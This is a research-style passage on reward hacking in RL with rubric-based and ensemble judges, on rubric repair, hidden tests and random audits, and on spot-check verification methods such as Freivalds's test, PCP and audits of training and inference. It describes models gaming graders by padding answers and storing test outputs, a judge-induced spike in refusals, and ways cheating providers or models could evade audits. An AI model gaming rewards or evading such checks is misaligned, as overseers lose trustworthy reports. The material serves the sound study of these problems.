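A more accurate judge reduces the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular checkpoints, they measured what share of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by all three of a set of leading models. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on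 medical questions and 19 and 28 per cent on science questions.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but they were of much the same kinds. Both judges often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, or counted something as stated when the answer only implied it. Choosing between these two judges at random would therefore leave many of the same tricks available.

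Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a stronger judge. They measured how much less likely the model was to write its rubric-guided answers when it couldn't see the rubric. In each of the four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three leading models' scores. A developer with a weak judge could use the gap to decide when to stop training, which may be a better remedy than dropout.

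### Averaging several graders

Before rubrics became common, researchers tried combining reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to give an answer a single score. Choosing one reward model at random gives the same expected score as averaging them all, so experiments with averages also suggest what a random choice could achieve.

Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that a group of reward models almost always worked better than one. But when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, choosing the answer with the highest average score still led to over-optimization. Using the lowest score in the group, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed, avoided it in that test. Drawing one model at random can't reproduce either rule, because its expected score is the average and both rules are stricter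 than that.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that groups of reward models worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Even the separately pretrained groups did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors.

Later theory explains the limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J graders whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

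σ²(1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ).

Averaging the scores of five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 leaves 60 per cent of a single grader's variance. At that correlation, adding more graders can never bring it below 50 per cent. Searching through more answers also makes it easier to find one whose score is too high. The upper limit on how much the winning answer's score overstates its quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so the part due to varying errors doubles when the search grows from 10 answers to 10,000.

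They also prove that the graders' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the graders share. If every grader overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that good. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that combining unbiased graders in training reduces hacking, but that if the graders share a bias, the model moves towards whatever that bias favours.

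Different graders can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. In another of Yue and Vance's experiments, models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B then refused to answer 98 per cent of new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. Replacing the judge with a majority vote of five made little difference, because the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers. The two models in the study then refused 85 and 95 per cent of such questions.

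### Gaps in the rubric

Even a perfect judge can't penalize a fault the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers from before and after medical training that used the stronger judge. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

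On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material, even when some of it was wrong or irrelevant.

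This is displacement, which dropping criteria can't prevent. Displacement also limits what we can conclude from the Rubric Dropout results. The stronger judge in those tests used rubrics too, so it could catch false claims to have met a criterion but might miss a general decline in quality. The new questions had different criteria, which helps somewhat, but HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward answers for including things.

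*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the criteria before training begins. In its method, RubricArmor, one language model writes a bad answer that still gets full marks under the current rubric. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the method accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria survive. The cycle runs up to seven times. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, and the repaired one also catches the wrong continent.

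The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model gave the better answer a higher score 70.1 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The best competing method reached 74.0 per cent and RubricArmor 77.1 per cent. Asking a model to describe possible faults without writing a bad answer reached 71.7 per cent, so writing the bad answer seems to matter. The repaired rubrics weren't much longer; on one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

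RubricArmor also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after training three models on 2,000 questions. Its lead held on all the measures that adjusted for length or style, which suggests that the models weren't just padding their answers. The evidence about hacking is indirect, because the judge was still a language model and the researchers didn't track a separate measure of quality during training. A model in training may also find tricks that the attacker missed, and if the judge that confirms faults makes an error, that error can end up in the rubric.

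Repair and random selection could work together. Repair raises the cost of faking the whole list, which selection alone can't do.

### Hidden tests and random audits

Programs are easier to check than medical advice because a developer can run them on test cases. If a model can see the tests, it may write a program that stores the expected outputs. Holding back some tests makes this harder, since the model can't store the output for an input it hasn't seen.

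Khalifa and colleagues use hidden tests this way in *Countdown-Code* (2026). For a set of programming problems, they showed the model up to three test cases and hid the rest. To identify cheating, they used a monitor that looked for programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. They didn't treat every program that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones as cheating, because an honest attempt can also contain a mistake.

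In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), about 30 per cent of a coding model's training attempts showed signs of over-fitting to the visible tests. These attempts passed final verification 51.6 per cent of the time, 8.4 points below the overall rate. This suggests that over-fitting didn't help attempts pass, but models may over-fit more often on hard problems, which they would fail anyway. Hidden tests are also secret but not necessarily random. To measure what randomness adds, an experiment would need to compare a fixed hidden test set with one redrawn at each training step, using success on tests that never affected training.

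Random audits have worked well in a small experiment that measured whether answers were actually correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) trained a model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked at only the last two digits. Each question included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

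The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers during training, checking every digit. They used the results to make wrong answers less likely, and adjusted each correction so that it didn't slow the rise in accepted answers. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2 per cent, close to the 97.2 per cent reached by auditing every accepted answer.

The audits worked because they examined what the ordinary checker ignored. Random selection only reduced the work of auditing. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking correct ones. For this task, changing what the ordinary checker examined might also have helped. If an answer had six digits and four of the hint's digits were wrong, a checker that checked only two digits, chosen at random, would accept the copied hint one time in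 fifteen.

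## Checks that catch every shortcut at a known rate

A checker that looked at two random digits out of six would usually catch a model that copied the hint, but a model whose answer had only one wrong digit would escape two times in three. When a check catches only crude errors, a strong optimizer can often find subtle ones. For some tasks, however, an overseer can design random checks that every wrong answer fails at a known rate, so a model can't improve its odds of escaping by searching for a subtler error.

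### Checking a matrix product without computing it

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published the classic example in 1977. It concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method of multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids needs about a billion multiplications.

Suppose a customer pays a computing company to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers, A and B, and the company returns a grid C. To test whether AB = C, the customer draws a random list x of 0s and 1s, one for each column of C. They multiply B by x and then A by the result, which gives A(Bx), and compare this with Cx. If C is right, the two always match. Each step multiplies a grid by a single list, so the trial takes about three million multiplications, instead of the billion it would take to multiply A by B directly.

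For a case small enough to do by hand, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the company returns a C with rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). The customer's draw has four possible results:

| Draw x | A(Bx) | Cx | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Caught |
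| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Caught |

A company that knew about the test might try to make its errors cancel out. If C had rows (5, 5) and (10, 12), the errors in the top row would cancel when x is (1, 1), so that draw would miss them. But (1, 0) would give 5 instead of 4, and (0, 1) would give 5 instead of 6, so half of the draws would still catch the company.

No wrong C has a better chance of passing than this, whatever the size of the grids. Etessami's lecture notes, *Randomized Algorithms*, give a short proof. For any wrong entry in C, the possible draws form pairs that differ only in whether x has a 0 or a 1 for that entry's column. Switching from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers, in the wrong entry's row, by the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both draws, so at least one draw in each pair catches the error.

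If the customer makes a fresh draw for each trial, a wrong C passes k trials with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for twenty trials. With grids of 1,000 rows and columns, twenty trials take about 60 million multiplications, or 6 per cent of the work of computing the product.

Drawing the entries of x from more than two numbers further lowers the chance that a wrong product passes. *Maverick* (2026), which applies the test to language models run on somebody else's computers, uses a finite number system. If the customer draws from all p numbers in the system, a wrong product passes a single trial with probability at most 1/p. The test saves no work when B is a single list of numbers, because checking that product takes as much work as computing it.

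### Why a stronger optimizer doesn't help

In the cost comparison, each possible x is one check, and the support S contains all of them. No wrong C passes every check in S, so F(S) is infinite. Partial faking also fails, because no wrong C passes more than half of the checks. After twenty trials, a company that submits a wrong answer is almost certain to lose L, so L needs to exceed the cost of the honest computation by only about one part in a million.

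Under any random scoring rule, an agent that maximizes its average score faces a fixed target. But here the right answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores less than a millionth, so the agent can score well only by being right. This guarantee is much broader than that of randomized smoothing, which covers only small changes to a picture.

Allowing unlimited attempts without penalty weakens the test. If the company could submit a million wrong answers, the chance that at least one would pass twenty trials is about 61 per cent. But that answer would be no more likely than before to pass the next twenty, so the company couldn't rely on it again. Running thirty trials instead of twenty would cut the chance that any of the million passes to about 0.1 per cent.

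More importantly, the company has to hand over C before the customer draws x. If it knew x would be (1, 0), it could put (4, 10) in the first column of C and anything in the second. Even for large grids, it could easily work out A(Bx) and write a C to match.

The test also depends on every error showing up in many of the possible checks. A customer could instead recompute randomly chosen entries of C. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so the work of one trial is enough to recompute 3,000 of the million entries. If only one entry were wrong, this would find it 0.3 per cent of the time, while one trial of Freivalds's test would find it at least half of the time.

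The customer also has to need the product AB. If somebody had typed the wrong numbers into A, the company's answer would pass every trial and still be useless.

### Proofs that spread every error

Most documents resemble the grid of separate entries. One false step can ruin a proof of several thousand pages, and a reader who checks a few random pages will probably miss it. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that rewriting the proof in a different format can avoid this problem. Arora, who helped prove this result, explains it in *How NP Got a New Definition*. It is known as the PCP theorem, for "probabilistically checkable proofs".

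A computer can rewrite the proof without making it much longer. The reader then examines a small number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, the reader will probably reject whatever the writer submits. Examining 300 bits reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in 10³⁰.

The new format uses ideas from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that people can recover it if part of it is corrupted. Copying every line many times would not work, because a dishonest writer could leave the false line out of the copies.

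In one of the codes Arora describes, the writer encodes the message 101 by answering, for every possible set of positions, whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. Three positions have eight possible sets, so the code consists of eight answers. If the middle bit changes from 0 to 1, the answer changes for each of the four sets that include the middle position. The codes for any two different messages differ in half of their answers, even if the messages differ in only one bit.

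The reader must also check that the writer really used the code. They can pick two sets at random, then look up the answers for both and for a third set containing the positions that are in exactly one of the two. In a genuine code, the third answer is "odd" exactly when one of the first two is "odd" and the other isn't. If the writer's list differs from every genuine code in at least 20 per cent of its answers, this check fails at least 10 per cent of the time. (A code of this kind doubles in length with every extra bit of the message, so the full theorem also uses more compact codes based on polynomials.)

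Freivalds's test uses the same idea. Multiplying by x mixes the entries of C together, so a single wrong entry affects at least half of the possible checks. Sudan (2009) writes in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that random checks can reveal the errors in a proof if its writer chooses the format carefully. However, the proof must be in a formal language that a computer can process, with exact rules for what counts as a valid step.

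### Cut-and-choose and committing before the draw

A simpler method works when someone can make many versions of the same thing. *The Cut-and-Choose Game and its Application to Cryptographic Protocols* (2016) describes a cut-and-choose protocol as one in which one party makes n versions, and the other checks some at random and uses the rest.

Suppose a supplier makes twenty copies of a program that should all give the same result. The customer opens ten at random to check them, runs the other ten and accepts the result that most of them give. To change the outcome, the supplier has to corrupt at least six copies, and all six must be among the ten that the customer doesn't open. The chance of that is about 1 in 185, and it falls if the supplier corrupts more than six.

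Cryptographers use this method with garbled circuits, scrambled programs that let two parties compute something together without revealing their data to each other. Opening a circuit to check it ruins its secrecy, so the user can't check the ones they will run. Early protocols needed about 128 circuits to reduce the chance of successful cheating to one in a trillion. *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* describes a protocol that needs only 40.

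The supplier must hand over every copy before the customer chooses which to open. When there is too much material to hand over, the supplier can commit to it by publishing a short digital fingerprint. The customer draws some items at random, the supplier reveals them, and the customer uses the fingerprint to confirm that they haven't changed. Unlike Freivalds's test, this check assumes a limit on the supplier's abilities, because a supplier who could find two sets of data with the same fingerprint could swap one for the other.

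Receipts, citations and computations can all be checked in this way. If a share s of the items is false and the overseer checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false item is at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If a tenth of a report's citations are invented, checking 29 of them finds at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time. If only one citation in 1,000 is invented, the same check finds a fake about 3 per cent of the time. Spot-checks therefore work better against an agent that wants to save effort than against one that wants to do harm, because saving effort requires skipping a lot of work, while a single false item may be enough to do harm.

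### Spot-checks on AI training and computation

Several recent systems apply these methods to AI. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) checks whether someone trained a neural network the way they say they did. The trainer saves and commits to the state of the network at regular intervals, and the verifier reruns ten random segments of 50 steps each. This works because a few steps from a saved state give almost exactly the same result each time. Repeating the whole training run wouldn't settle the question, because two honest runs with different random starting points produce different networks.

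The researchers tested the system on small networks with at most 500,000 parameters. It rejected every run in which the trainer had tampered with the updates or corrupted the training data, because both kinds of cheating affected every segment. When the trainer had invented a tenth of the run, between 31 and 47 per cent of runs passed, depending on the type of network. The formula predicts at most 35 per cent, and the researchers traced the highest figure mainly to unlucky draws. Only 2 to 4 per cent of runs passed when the trainer had invented 30 per cent of the run, and none passed when the trainer had invented half.

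Statistical tests for suspicious patterns in the training records did little better than guessing at spotting invented runs, because the forger had copied the patterns from real training. Rerunning the steps did expose the invented runs, because the forger had not done the computation.

Even so, *SciCheck* doesn't make F(S) infinite. Other researchers had shown that records forged with less work than honest training could pass a similar earlier system. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test forgeries designed to survive rerunning. A trainer who tampered with a single segment, perhaps to plant a hidden weakness, would also escape detection at least 88 per cent of the time.

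The timing of the draw matters here too. If the verifier reveals the chosen segments gradually during training, the trainer can invent everything after the tenth one without risk. *OVIG* (2026), another system for auditing training, avoids this by using public random numbers to choose what to check only after the provider has committed to the final model and the evidence for it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes similar spot-checks for companies that fine-tune and run private models on a customer's behalf.

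Customers may also want to know whether a company ran the model they paid for. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a model's computation into chunks and has the company commit to the values that pass between them. The verifier then samples some chunks, and the company produces a cryptographic proof that it computed each one correctly. The company must always prove the chunks that contain the customer's question and the model's answer.

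For Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, the company proved three random chunks out of 161, plus the two compulsory ones. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to verify. But if one of the 161 chunks were wrong, a draw of three would include it only 1.9 per cent of the time. If the fault persisted, finding it with 95 per cent probability would take 160 separate audits. Lim and Yong point out that their method, unlike a probabilistically checkable proof, has no error-correcting code to spread one bad chunk across many checks.

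They also measured what happens when the draw depends only on the company's own commitment. A dishonest company can invent some values, commit to them, see which chunks the draw selects, and start again if those chunks would expose the fraud. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if a draw would expose the fraud 999 times in 1,000, the company could expect to escape after about 12.5 seconds. The verifier must therefore accept only one commitment per request, then draw the chunks using random numbers that the company couldn't have known when it committed. It also needs a rule for companies that refuse to answer after an unfavourable draw.

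A different problem is that AI chips round their results slightly, so a verifier using Freivalds's test has to allow small differences. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the test on three kinds of chip and found that it caught between 48 and 83 per cent of errors right at the allowed limit. The guarantee therefore covers only errors clearly larger than normal rounding, and a cheater can get away with smaller ones.

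### Claims that may fail no check

All of these systems verify that somebody carried out a specified computation. A customer who learns that the right model produced an answer still doesn't know whether the answer is true.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when a person can safely accept a model's claim after questioning the model about it. They conclude that a passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the model answers. Their analysis also allows for human error. If a person carries out each trial of Freivalds's test correctly 90 per cent of the time, a wrong product has at most a 55 per cent chance of passing one trial and at most about a six in a million chance of passing twenty. But if every mistake made a correct product fail, it would pass all twenty only 12 per cent of the time.

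A known chance of catching a shortcut can still be too small to be useful. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and the schedule has to meet 100 requirements. A bad schedule might break only one of them, so a random check would find the problem one time in 100. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who does each check correctly 90 per cent of the time would need 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5 per cent, so it would be quicker to check all 100 requirements once.

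They also report simulations in which one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without any known failure rate. On a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted only 6 to 9 per cent of the wrong answers that the researchers told Sonnet to defend. On harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet was simply trying to answer correctly. Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25 per cent of its right ones, so getting past Haiku's questions was no sign that an answer was right.

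For many safety claims, a random check has only a tiny chance of exposing a violation. Suppose a payment program works correctly unless a customer enters one secret 30-digit code. The program is unsafe, but testing a random code would reveal this only one time in 10³⁰. To do better, an overseer would need a format that makes the fault show up in many checks, as the PCP theorem does for proofs. The overseer would first have to define "safe" precisely enough to write such a proof.

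Claims about quality or intent are even harder to check, because people may not agree on what would make them false. A misleading essay can have accurate citations and correct arithmetic. A model that behaves well only because it expects a reward can pass every test that an honest model passes. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgments from their guarantees for this reason. They add that checking a formal version of a claim doesn't show that it faithfully translates the original.

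*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to computations that sometimes consult a person or the web. One of its two methods requires that a small share of wrong answers from these sources wouldn't change the result. The other requires that the answers follow a simple mathematical formula (a low-degree polynomial). But as Zhang and colleagues point out, such methods define what is correct by the human judgments. If a model can write an answer that fools most of the people it might consult, the method will certify it as correct.
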